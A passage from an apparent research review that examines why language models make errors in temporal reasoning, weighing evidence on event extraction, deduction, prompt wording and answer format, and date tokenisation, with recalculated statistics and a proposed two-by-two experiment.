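How strongly this result counts against autoregressive deduction depends on what input Llama received. Tran describes the condition only as "direct LLM autoregressive QA". If Llama had the same structured facts as the solver, it had little left to extract, and many of its errors were probably in deduction. If it had to read the facts in prose, the comparison doesn't separate extraction errors from deduction errors. Tran says that all methods ran under identical settings, which suggests that the inputs were the same, but he doesn't show a prompt.

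For TempReason L1, the form of the input hardly matters, because the questions contain no events. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) divides TempReason into three levels. L2 questions ask what was true at a given time, such as which team a footballer played for, and L3 questions ask what came before or after something else. L1 questions ask only for the date a certain number of years and months before or after another date. The L1 test set has 4,000 questions, which matches the 4,000 out of 4,000 that Tran reports.

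A level 1 question might ask for the date 2 years and 3 months before May 2010. A program can count months from year zero:

12 × 2010 + 5 = 24,125
24,125 − 27 = 24,098 = 12 × 2008 + 2

The answer is February 2008. The question has no story to interpret and no intervals to relate, so an event graph has almost nothing to represent.

Llama's 46.8% on these questions therefore can't be due to a failure to extract events. It could be due to poor arithmetic, the way the tokeniser splits dates, or the answer format. Tran also reports no false positives or false negatives on the structured sets, terms that suit yes-or-no questions better than ones that ask for a date. If he turned the date questions into yes-or-no questions, 46.8% might be no better than guessing.

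Autoregression isn't a good explanation for these errors either. In 2023, Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 200 level 1 questions, and it answered 30.5% exactly right. But T5-base, a much smaller model that also writes its answers one token at a time, got 100% on the full test set after training on 400,000 examples.

### Repairs that helped and repairs that never started

The best evidence for Tran's view comes from TimeX-NLI. The pipeline scored 68.4% without the signal and 75.1% with it, using the same model and a symbolic reasoner both times. If the signal improved the score by triggering repairs to the graph or retrieving missing text, a faulty representation caused at least 6.7 points of the loss.

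The full pipeline made 276 false-positive and 97 false-negative errors on this set. These 373 errors amount to an error rate of 24.9%, which implies about 1,500 questions, enough that a gain of 6.7 points is unlikely to be chance. Most of the remaining errors were wrong "yes" answers, so either the repaired graphs still contained false relations or the solver accepted claims it should have rejected.

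The pattern on TRACIE was quite different. All 249 errors were false negatives, meaning that the system answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". The accuracy of 50.2% means that 49.8% of the answers were wrong, so the number of questions was

249 / 0.498 = 500

Rounding doesn't change this. A score that rounds to 50.2% lies between 50.15% and 50.25%, so the number of questions is between 499.5 and 500.5. The system therefore answered 251 questions correctly.

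The system never wrongly answered "yes", so if P of the 500 correct answers were "yes", it answered "yes" P − 249 times. Guessing gets about half of TRACIE right, so P was probably close to 250. If P was exactly 250, the system answered "yes" once and "no" 499 times. If P was 260, it answered "yes" 11 times. The rule-based solver scored exactly 50.0%, which is what a program that always answered "no" would score on a set with 250 of each answer.

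Two of the other TRACIE scores, 50.1% and 50.3%, are impossible in a single run on these 500 questions, because each question is worth 0.2 percentage points. The model alone and the pipeline without the signal must have answered a different number of questions, or their scores are averages over several runs. Either way, all four methods scored no better than guessing, and the differences between them are too small to matter.

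Tran attributes the false negatives to missing events. If the story never mentions that Tom avoided certain foods, the model doesn't add that event to the graph, and the solver can't prove anything about it. This is plausible, but anything else that prevents a proof would also produce a "no". The solver might lack a rule about what people with braces avoid, or fail to match the event in the question to an event in the graph. To find the cause, Tran would have to give the solver correct graphs for the same stories.

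The inconsistency signal stayed low on TRACIE even when the answers were wrong. It responds to contradictions and to the model's uncertainty, but a graph can be consistent even if it is missing an event or has a wrong relation that doesn't contradict the others.

Sakhawat and colleagues found the same problem in their stories. When they asked for each relation and its converse, the two answers disagreed for 0.3% to 37.6% of pairs, depending on the model. A program then replaced each set of answers with the closest consistent timeline it could find, but this hardly changed the accuracy of the relations the models had supplied. The overall score improved mostly because the program filled in missing answers, and guessing the most common relation filled them in better than the program did.

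### Errors that remain when the evidence is available

If extraction were the only bottleneck, a model should rarely make mistakes once it has the relevant dates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, looked for such mistakes in a memory system for AI agents. The system stores past conversations, links them in a graph and retrieves up to ten to answer a question. They audited the system's answers to 29 temporal questions, 22 of which were wrong.

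In 12 of the 22 errors, the model didn't receive all the necessary evidence. The system had stored it, but in three cases at least one necessary conversation was too far away in the graph, and in nine the system ranked one too low. In the other 10 errors, the model had all the evidence and still answered incorrectly. Seven of these were errors in calculating a duration, and three were errors in ordering events or interpreting words such as "first".

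In one case, the model had the dates when a user bought running shoes (January 10) and when some shoelaces broke (January 24), but it answered that 25 days had passed instead of 14. In another, it had the dates for setting up a router (January 15) and a thermostat (February 10), but it answered that the thermostat came first.

These errors are hard to blame on extraction, since the dates were available and the deductions were simple. They made up about 45% of the 22 errors sampled, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be from about 27% to 65%. Wang and colleagues also caution that an error at this stage could reflect a faulty evaluation of the answer. The other 12 errors occurred in retrieval, so we can't tell from the audit how often the model would have misread a text.

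Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, reached a similar conclusion with harder questions, about causes and about what would have happened if an event had not occurred. Their pipeline, TCR-Agent, has a model extract a graph of events and causes, check it against the text and then reason with both. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 51.3% to 70.4%, while the prompts from Xiong and colleagues' pipeline raised it only to 57.1%.

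Yang and colleagues then classified the errors in 200 answers per method from Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. They found what they call a rule inference mismatch, which they attribute to weak deduction, in 13.0% of the answers with TCR-Agent and 13.8% with TISER, an earlier method in which the model writes a timeline and reviews its own reasoning. TCR-Agent greatly reduced the other two main types of error, which concerned time boundaries and broken causal chains. They conclude that an external graph improves the structure of the reasoning but doesn't fix the deduction.

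This is some evidence against Tran, but the model extracted the graphs itself, so what looked like an error in applying a rule could have been correct reasoning from a wrong graph. Giving the model verified graphs would have ruled this out.

Yang and colleagues also built TCR-Former, which adds a trained component for representing events to Qwen-3-8B. Only 2.8% of its answers had rule inference errors, even though it wrote them token by token. This would count against the autoregressive explanation, but some of the deduction errors may have moved to the "other" category instead of disappearing. TCR-Former got about 24% of the whole benchmark wrong, and the three main types of error account for less than 10 points of that. If the 200 answers were typical, at least 14 points fell into "other", compared with about 9 for TCR-Agent.

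### The missing experiment

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of extraction and deduction. For each story in a set, researchers would prepare a correct event graph, checked by people, and have the model extract its own. The model and a solver would then each answer the same questions from both graphs, giving four scores.

Existing studies have tested parts of this design. Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT level 2 questions with either a Wikipedia article or a short list of the relevant facts and their correct dates. ChatGPT did the reasoning in both cases, and got 8.5% of the answers exactly right with the article and 47.5% with the list. A solver given the same list should get nearly all of them right, because the list contains every possible answer and its dates.

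*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) compared two small open models, Gemma and Llama, with a solver on 210 generated problems about legal deadlines and chains of dependent dates. The models and the solver were all given the true facts. The solver got every problem right, while Gemma got 78% and Llama 20%. Even with the true facts given, part of the difficulty was in reading. Gemma got at least 90% of the chains right but only 47% of the deadlines whose periods were worded vaguely.

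Zhyrko and colleagues also tested a complete pipeline on 427 variations of real employment cases, each requiring a decision on whether a claim had met its deadline. On the cases that both methods answered, the pipeline was right 90.2% of the time and a model answering directly was right 61.2%. But the pipeline declined to answer about a third of the cases. When they counted these as errors, the pipeline scored 60.4% and the model scored 64.6%. They attribute most of the pipeline's trouble to choosing the wrong event as the start of the period.

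The models that answered directly also sometimes contradicted their own working. GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions gave 21 responses on seven rulings from real cases, and in six of them the model called a claim timely after its own working had shown that the claim was late. These were neither extraction errors nor calculation errors. If the models wrote the verdict before the arithmetic, they may have committed to it too early.

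*Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning* covers the remaining comparison, between a solver and a model that both use extracted timelines. Because these studies used different questions and models, their results can't be combined into one table. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what the full experiment could show.

| Invented case | True graph, solver | True graph, model | Extracted graph, solver | Extracted graph, model |
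|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 100% | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| C | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

When the model does both steps, it scores 57% in case A and in case B, so an ordinary benchmark would show no difference between them. But most of the loss comes from extraction in case A and from deduction in case B.

In case A, replacing the true graph with the extracted one lowers the score by 40 points when the solver does the deduction and by 38 when the model does. Replacing the solver with the model lowers the score by 5 points with the true graph and by 3 with the extracted one. Averaging each pair splits the total loss of 43 points into 39 from extraction and 4 from deduction. In case B, the same calculation gives 4 from extraction and 39 from deduction.

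The cost of using the model instead of the solver may depend on which graph they receive. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is the difference between the two costs:

interaction = (true, solver − true, model) − (extracted, solver − extracted, model)

In case A, the interaction is (100 − 95) − (60 − 57) = 2 points. A small positive interaction is expected because some questions go wrong at both steps but count as only one wrong answer. If 40% of the graphs lead to a wrong answer and the model independently makes a wrong deduction 5% of the time, both happen on 2% of questions.

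Case C resembles the result in *Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning*. With extracted graphs, the model and the solver score the same, so the model seems to deduce perfectly. With true graphs, the model scores 20 points below the solver. The interaction is (100 − 80) − (60 − 60) = 20 points, of which chance overlap between extraction and deduction errors explains only 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 points. The other 12 points are answers that the model got right even though correct deduction from the extracted graph would have got them wrong. The model may have guessed, used facts memorized in training, or detected that the graph was implausible.

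The loss in case C can be divided between extraction and deduction in more than one way. Averaging attributes 30 points to extraction and 10 to deduction, but a better graph would expose deduction errors that are now hidden. A negative interaction would instead mean that mistakes in the graph make the model's own reasoning worse, for example because it generates steps that explain away a contradiction.

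Tran reports a solver's scores on two datasets when it is given what he regards as the true structure, and on two different datasets when it is given extracted graphs. The drop from 100% to 50.2% therefore reflects both the effect of extraction and the difference between two tasks, a date calculation and a story about braces. He also doesn't report a score that clearly shows how well the model reasons from a true graph.

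Replacing one stage's output with correct annotations is not technically difficult. *TimelineAgent* (2026) reports doing this for several stages of a system that builds timelines from news and other documents. It concludes that finding and selecting the relevant events is the most critical stage. Extending this method to the two-by-two design would mainly require a second reasoner and a set of checked graphs.

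The experimenters would have to make sure that the information in the graph reaches the model. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a memory system whose graph contained the dates but did not always show them to the model. When the researchers added the dates to the prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy on 133 temporal questions rose from 51.9% to 93.2% with the same graph. Without this precaution, a model could appear bad at deduction when it had never received the dates.

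Even a complete two-by-two experiment would show where the errors occur, but not whether autoregression causes them. The model also writes the event graph one token at a time, so autoregression could also cause errors in the graph.

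## Changing the wording, the order of facts or the answer format

Researchers can also reword the question, shuffle the facts, write the dates differently or ask for the answer in another form, without changing the correct answer or the deduction that leads to it. If accuracy changes, the difficulty of the deduction can't explain the change.

Autoregressive deduction may still explain the errors that remain with the best wording. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right with one wording and 40% with another. The wording accounts for the 30-point difference, but the model still got 30% wrong with the better wording, and all of those errors could be failures of deduction.

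Rewording a prompt can also change how much a model writes before it answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for only the final answer to questions in maths, logic and language. Many models wrote long answers anyway, often including their reasoning. When the researchers tried four wordings of the sentence asking for the answer, some models wrote long answers much more often under one wording than another, and all of these models scored higher when they wrote more. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, the wording hardly mattered.

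Rewording a question can lower accuracy because the model writes out less of its reasoning. This fits the part of the autoregressive explanation that theory supports, which is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to answer. A large effect of wording is therefore not necessarily evidence against a deduction problem.

### Deadlines in two wordings

Marín found that wording had very large effects on a simple temporal task, and he concludes that language models need a new kind of architecture. He tested eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on eight yes-or-no questions about deadlines, and in four of the questions the deadline had passed. In one, a chemical spill requires a specialist team within 20 minutes, and the alert went out 25 minutes ago, so it is too late. In another, a stroke patient needs a drug within 30 minutes of the first symptoms, which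 began 25 minutes ago, so there is still time. The model only has to compare two numbers.

Three models answered all eight questions correctly when Marín used conversational prompts, but they did worse when he used structured prompts that explicitly asked for a yes or a no. He also fine-tuned five models on 200 generated examples and tested them again with the structured prompts.

| Model | Conversational prompts | Structured prompts | Structured prompts after fine-tuning |
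|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Phi-3-mini | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | no figure | 62.5% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no figure | 25% | 62.5% |

Marín argues that the models matched familiar phrasings instead of checking the deadlines, and that they can't reliably learn to check them through next-token prediction, even with fine-tuning. He calls for architectures that represent time continuously and check constraints in a separate component.

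Eight questions are too few to support this. Each question counts for 12.5 percentage points, so Qwen answered three fewer correctly and Phi-3 two fewer. A score of five out of eight is compatible with a true accuracy from about 31% to 86%, and a perfect score is compatible with anything above about 68%. Marín expects a repeat of the study to score within 5 to 10 points of his results, but a single changed answer would move a score by more than that.

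Together, the three models lost 10 of their 24 correct answers. Some loss was likely even with the same prompt, because the models' output was partly random and a perfect score can only fall. But a loss of 10 is large enough that something about the second procedure probably lowered the scores.

The wording may not have caused this result, because Marín also changed how he extracted the answers. He used flexible rules for the conversational prompts and strict rules for the structured ones, so the same correct answer could be marked right in the first test and wrong in the second. Asking for a yes or no may also have led the models to write less reasoning.

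DeepSeek's model, whose score fell furthest, was trained to write a long chain of thought, but Marín cut off every response after 200 tokens. Some of its responses may have ended before they reached an answer. It scored 37.5% and Llama scored 25%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. With eight questions, such low scores could be bad luck, but unreadable answers would also lower them.

The fine-tuning results are just as uncertain. The changes ranged from a gain of 37.5 points for Llama (three more correct answers) to a loss of 25 for Phi-3 (two fewer). Across all five models, correct answers rose from 21 to 26 out of 40. Every training example included a yes or a no, so the models may have learned the answer format that the strict rules required. If they did learn to check deadlines, this counts against Marín's conclusion, because their architecture hadn't changed. Marín himself calls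 the skill "learnable" elsewhere in the paper.

Some of the published scores also can't be right. Marín reports that two models, Jamba and RWKV-6, answered yes to every question, but gives them 0%. Since half the deadlines were still open, they should have scored 50%. He gives a third model, Mamba, 45.5%, which is impossible on eight questions each asked once.

Even a much larger version of this study couldn't show that autoregression causes the failures, because all eight models generate one token at a time. Mamba, RWKV-6 and Jamba replace some or all of the transformer's attention with other mechanisms, but this changes how they process earlier text, not how they generate new text. Marín didn't build or test the architecture he recommends. He attributes the differences between models mainly to their training data. That explanation fits his results better, since three autoregressive models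 answered every question correctly with the conversational prompts.

### Answers lost in a table

Sakhawat and colleagues isolated the effect of format more cleanly by scoring the same tables of relations in two ways. One way used a strict program that discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols.

The more lenient program reads a faulty row once from the left and once from the right, and keeps the symbols on which both readings agree. Suppose a story has six events, and the row for the first event has seven symbols instead of six: a dash for the event itself, four "befores", a "during" and another "before". Both readings give "before" for the second, third and fourth events, so the program keeps those. The readings disagree on the fifth and sixth, so the program leaves those blank. It then fills some of the gaps from the other half of the table, where the model gave the relation between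 the same two events in the opposite direction.

The table shows the share of event pairs for which each program found an answer. The last two columns cover only the pairs that the strict program could read.

| Model | Answers found, strict | Answers found, lenient | Correct among strict answers | Score for always answering "before" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0% | 83.6% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
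| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 87.0% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 97.9% | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5% | 63.6% | 58.5% | 62.4% |

A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, wrote almost no usable rows. When missing answers were counted as wrong, the lenient program made a big difference to the other models' accuracy over all pairs. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy rose from 35% to 58%, and DeepSeek's from 45% to about 63%.

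Most of the missing answers came from long stories. In stories with at most 15 events, the strict program could read about 97% or more of the answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. In stories with more than 40 events, it could read 34%, 10% and 31%, respectively. The accuracy on readable answers therefore somewhat overstates how well the models did overall, because a disproportionate share of those answers came from short stories.

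Format explains much less of the difficulty with rare relations. DeepSeek's macro-F1, which gives all thirteen relations equal weight, rose only from 0.270 to 0.301 with the lenient program. The models still missed nearly all the overlaps. DeepSeek labelled 24% of the "overlaps" pairs as "before". Its wrong answers for "overlaps" pairs usually had only one of the four endpoint comparisons wrong.

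Across all relations, the models most often made mistakes when comparing the end of the first event with the start of the second. Stories seldom state when an event ends, so the model has to estimate this from general knowledge. The human annotators had to do the same, and Sakhawat and colleagues haven't yet measured how well the annotators agree, so some of these errors could be reasonable differences of interpretation.

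DeepSeek rarely contradicted itself, although we might expect the models to do so often if bad deduction caused most of their errors. It gave a relation for every pair of events in 242 stories, and in 212 of them (88%) all its answers fit a single timeline. The same was true of the answer key in 91% of stories. About a quarter of DeepSeek's readable answers were still wrong, which is possible because a consistent timeline can misplace an event.

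This is some evidence against the autoregressive explanation, since DeepSeek wrote its answers one token at a time and still kept them consistent. But a model can be consistent without working out the order of events. If it always assumed the events happened in the order listed, it would never contradict itself and would be right about most pairs. Qwen did worse on this test too. Only 19 of its 114 complete answers described a possible timeline.

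### Stories told out of order

The strongest models in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues had particular trouble with flashbacks. In about 24% of the pairs where one event came before the other, the story mentioned the later event first. The prompt also listed events, usually but not always in the story's order. DeepSeek got 91 to 92% of its readable answers on these pairs right when the story, the list or both gave the true order. When both reversed it, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 74% and GPT-6-Luna's fell to 71%.

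Gemini seems to have relied on the order of events in the list. Its accuracy was below 40% whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the story. But these comparisons involve different pairs of events, so the pairs in flashbacks may also have been harder for other reasons.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, controlled the order of facts directly. They started with a chain of causes, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. They then had a language model write a story that mentioned either the causes or the effects first. The reversed story in this example opens with the fundraiser, which the wine tasting had made possible, and then goes back to the exhibition that had led to the tasting. They asked models whether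 one event had caused another, directly or indirectly.

GPT-4o did very well when a story gave causes before effects and much worse when it gave effects first, especially with long causal chains. Asking it to reason step by step, or showing it worked examples, made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models followed the same pattern. The stories were clear. Pairs of graduate students read a sample of 450, and both students reconstructed the chain exactly in at least 97% of them.

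The study is about causes rather than time, but a cause comes before its effect, so a model that mistakes the first event mentioned for the cause also gets the order of events wrong.

GPT-4o could often work out the correct chain even when it answered the question wrongly. When Yamin and colleagues asked it to write down the whole chain and used a program to read the answer from that chain, GPT-4o did as well on reversed stories as on ordinary ones. But when they gave GPT-4o its own chain along with the story and asked the question again, the improvement disappeared.

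This is a problem for Tran's view that deduction succeeds once the event graph is correct. Here the model extracted a good graph and then failed to use it, although the answer required little more than checking which event came first. The comparison isn't perfectly even, at least in the tests based on real causes, because the request for a chain included the information that all the events formed a single chain, and the ordinary question didn't.

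GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on stories that contradicted what it had learned about the world, such as one in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier. On stories that GPT-4o wrote from a database of causes, it answered 99.8% of the questions correctly when the story agreed with what it had learned and 67.2% when it didn't. Reading the answers from its extracted chains raised the second figure to 98.7%. The length and form of the deduction can't explain these errors, since only the content had changed.

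The results don't point to autoregression either. GPT-4o wrote its correct chains one token at a time, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did about as well on reversed stories as on ordinary ones. The models may simply have learned from ordinary text that stories usually mention causes first.

The order of facts can affect a model's accuracy even when the problem doesn't tell a story. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models generally do better when "if A then B" comes before "if B then C" than when it comes after. Reordering the rules can lower accuracy by more than 30%, even though the conclusion is the same. The models in *Test of Time* were also sensitive to the order of the facts.

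These results could support the autoregressive explanation, since reading from left to right might make some connections harder to find. But most people state their premises in a helpful order, so the models have probably had less practice with other orders, which could also explain the results. Testing models on shuffled rules doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How to test the effect of format fairly

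Most of an apparent effect of wording can come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt, when a program scored it by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

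Wording still had some effect on individual questions. People checked the answers to a sample of 300 questions from six benchmarks, and for 27% of the questions, correctness varied across the 12 prompts. An average can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse.

Comparisons of answer formats also need equally detailed instructions. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared a short request for step-by-step reasoning with a long prompt that required the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The long prompt also asked for more analysis, so Fan added a third prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. On hard competition maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the short prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The extra instructions therefore lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another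 28.

Much of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from running out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini also did much worse with JSON, even when Fan allowed four times as many tokens. Both models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could reason in prose first and then convert the result to JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with all three prompts.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found a similar pattern on tests that included logic puzzles. All six open models tested lost accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a structured format. Three of the four commercial models lost almost none when no software enforced the format. One of the three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done so badly in Fan's test. Fan's harder problems, elaborate JSON template and token limit may explain the difference. The models in both studies write one token at a time, so that alone can't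 explain why formatting lowers accuracy.

A fair version of Marín's experiment would use the same deadline questions with every prompt and change one thing at a time. It would combine each wording with each answer format, so that researchers could measure the two effects separately. It would also need far more than 200 questions, because with 200, a score of 62.5% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

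The model should have the same opportunity to reason in every condition. The researchers could let it reason freely before each answer, or begin the answer themselves and cut it off after a few tokens, as Ariel and colleagues did. Asking for a short answer isn't enough, because the models gave long answers about a third of the time even when Ariel and colleagues forbade any working "under any circumstances". The researchers should also score every response both strictly and by its content, and count unreadable or cut-off responses separately.

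Asking each question in two opposite forms would reveal models that favour one answer. A model that always says yes, for example, would give contradictory answers to every pair. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such pairs, for example whether astronaut A flew before astronaut B and whether A flew after B. For the chemical spill, the two questions could be whether the team can still arrive in time and whether it has missed the deadline.

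Each deadline question could also have a counterpart that requires the same comparison of numbers but doesn't involve time, such as whether 25 litres of water will fit in a 20-litre tank. If a structured prompt lowered accuracy equally on both, the problem would be with the prompt or the scoring, not with temporal reasoning.

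## How dates are split into tokens and represented inside the model

A date's format can affect how a tokeniser splits it. In YYYYMMDD format, 12 March 2025 is 20250312, which some tokenisers split into 202, 503 and 12. This split separates the last digit of the year from the rest and joins it to the month.

If splitting dates badly into tokens causes many of the errors in temporal reasoning, those errors begin before the model does any deduction. Researchers have looked for the effects of bad splits in models' answers and internal activations.

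### Measuring a bad split

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compare a tokeniser's output with an ideal split into year, month and day. Their date fragmentation ratio is

F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. Each is otherwise 0. N is the number of tokens, and N_b is the number in the ideal split. θ is one minus the cosine similarity of the actual and ideal lists of tokens. If no token repeats within a list, the cosine is the number of shared tokens divided by the square root of the product of the lists' lengths.

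For 20250312, both lists have three tokens and share only "12". The cosine is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3, so θ is 2/3. The tokeniser broke up the year and month, but there was no separator to lose and there are no extra tokens:

F = 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.30

An ideal split scores 0. The ratio is only a rough measure, and some published values don't match the formula. For 10271606 split into eight single digits, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.30 = 0.65, but the published value is 0.55.

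### Fragmentation and accuracy

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao tested models on 6,500 examples, made by rewriting the dates in 1,050 questions in several formats. The models scored 88 to 97% when judging whether two strings, such as 20251403 and March 14th 2025, meant the same date, although guessing helps on a yes-or-no test. They scored 24 to 65% on date arithmetic and 9 to 53% on questions about a passage, such as which team a footballer played for on a certain date.

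Accuracy tended to be lower where fragmentation was higher. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. Fragmentation therefore accounts for at most about 37% of the variation in accuracy in the first comparison and 18% in the second (the squares of the correlations).

Some of the link between date fragmentation and accuracy probably has another cause. Models did best on dates from 2010 to 2025 and worse on older and future ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, although its tokeniser fragments dates from all periods about equally, with ratios between 0.27 and 0.30. The models were probably just trained on more text about recent years. Qwen2.5-7B was also more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B at date arithmetic (41% against 35%), although its tokeniser breaks dates into single digits and has a much higher average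 ratio (0.55 against 0.29). Bhatia and colleagues did not test the effect of tokenisation directly by training the same model twice with different tokenisers.

### Reassembling the pieces

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the fact well on new examples, the activations contain it in an easily readable form.

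Bhatia and colleagues trained probes to detect whether two dates written in different formats were the same date. The table shows the earliest layer at which a probe reached 80% accuracy, and that layer's depth as a share of the total number of layers.

| Model | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Layer 12 (50%) | Never |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Layer 15 (54%) | Layer 16 (57%) |
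| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 8 (22%) | Layer 21 (58%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 4 (14%) | Layer 17 (61%) |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models put the pieces of a date back together sooner. That fits the older dates, and future dates gave the same layers. It doesn't fit the recent dates, on which the models were otherwise most accurate. They suggest that the tokeniser splits the "20" at the start of recent years unevenly, but Qwen's tokeniser always produces single digits. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have been detecting matching digits rather than a reassembled date, since two different dates from the same 15 years share more digits than two dates from different centuries.

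They also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces of a date. When the question was whether 03122025 is a valid date, the pieces were 031, 220 and 25, and the highest-scoring path ran from 25 to 220 to 031 and then to the answer. For most of the 100 dates they traced, the order was not year, month, day. They acknowledge that they haven't validated the tracing method, so the result is tentative.

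### Five languages and three calendars

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared fragmentation with another possible cause of errors, the way a model represents time internally, in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, MultiTempBench, starts with 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and whether an event came before or after a date. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote the dates in four formats per language, which gives 750 × 5 × 4 = 15,000 examples. Some formats use the Islamic Hijri calendar or the Chinese lunar calendar. They asked 20 models for direct answers.

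The study trained linear probes to recover the year, month and day from the model's activations. It calls the probes' accuracy temporal linearity and measures it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. High linearity means that a model's activations for 1990, 1991, 1992 and so on lie roughly in order along a line.

The table shows how closely each measure was correlated with accuracy.

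| Language | Fragmentation and date arithmetic | Temporal linearity and all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | Weak | 0.75 |
| German | Weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers gave a similar result. Fragmentation was the better predictor in Arabic and Hausa, which the researchers say have less training text. In English, German and Chinese, fragmentation had almost no effect, and linearity was the better predictor. The researchers suggest that models learn to handle split dates in languages that are common in their training data.

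But fragmentation can't explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English. By the researchers' measure, every tokeniser they list fragments ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones. Llama 3's average is 0.12 for Hausa and 0.34 for English, yet Llama-3.1-8B answered 41% of the Hausa questions correctly and 67% of the English ones. Fragmentation doesn't explain the differences between models well either. Gemma 3 fragments ordinary Hausa dates far more than OpenAI's gpt-oss (0.33 against 0.13), but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 46% of the Hausa questions right and gpt-oss-20B got 2%. The amount of Hausa in a model's training data probably matters more.

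Linearity might not cause correct answers either. Good training in a language could produce both linear activations and correct answers, and Bhatia and colleagues describe their analysis of model internals as correlational.

Even if both factors cause errors, they do so in how dates are taken in and represented, not in deduction. Bad splits are also not specific to autoregressive models, since any model with the same tokeniser gets the same pieces.

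### Information that a model doesn't need

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers can use ablation, which means removing something from a model and checking what stops working. They pick a direction u in the activations, written as a vector of length 1, and subtract the part of the activations x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

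For example, if x = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4), which removes the information in the first number and leaves the second unchanged. A subspace is a set of several directions, and researchers can remove all of them together.

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd (the answer is 99). The model answered 42% of them correctly. A linear probe on an early layer recovered the day of the year almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The probe predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position in the year, so that December 31st counted as close to January 1st.

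When the researchers removed the directions that the probe used, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as when they removed random directions. They then used a version of distributed alignment search, which uses training to adjust a subspace until intervening on it changes the model's answers in a chosen way. Removing the four-dimensional subspace it found reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. Removing a subspace found this way also eliminated nearly all correct answers in three other models, which had up to 9 billion parameters.

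The probe's subspace was almost perpendicular to the damaging subspace found by the search, and no closer to it than a random plane would be. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random planes are expected to meet at about arccos √(2/2304) = 88.3°, and the measured angle was about the same.

Fadnavis and colleagues also probed a version of Pythia 1.4B with random weights, and the probe predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.956. Even an untrained network produces different activations for different dates, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to represent time.

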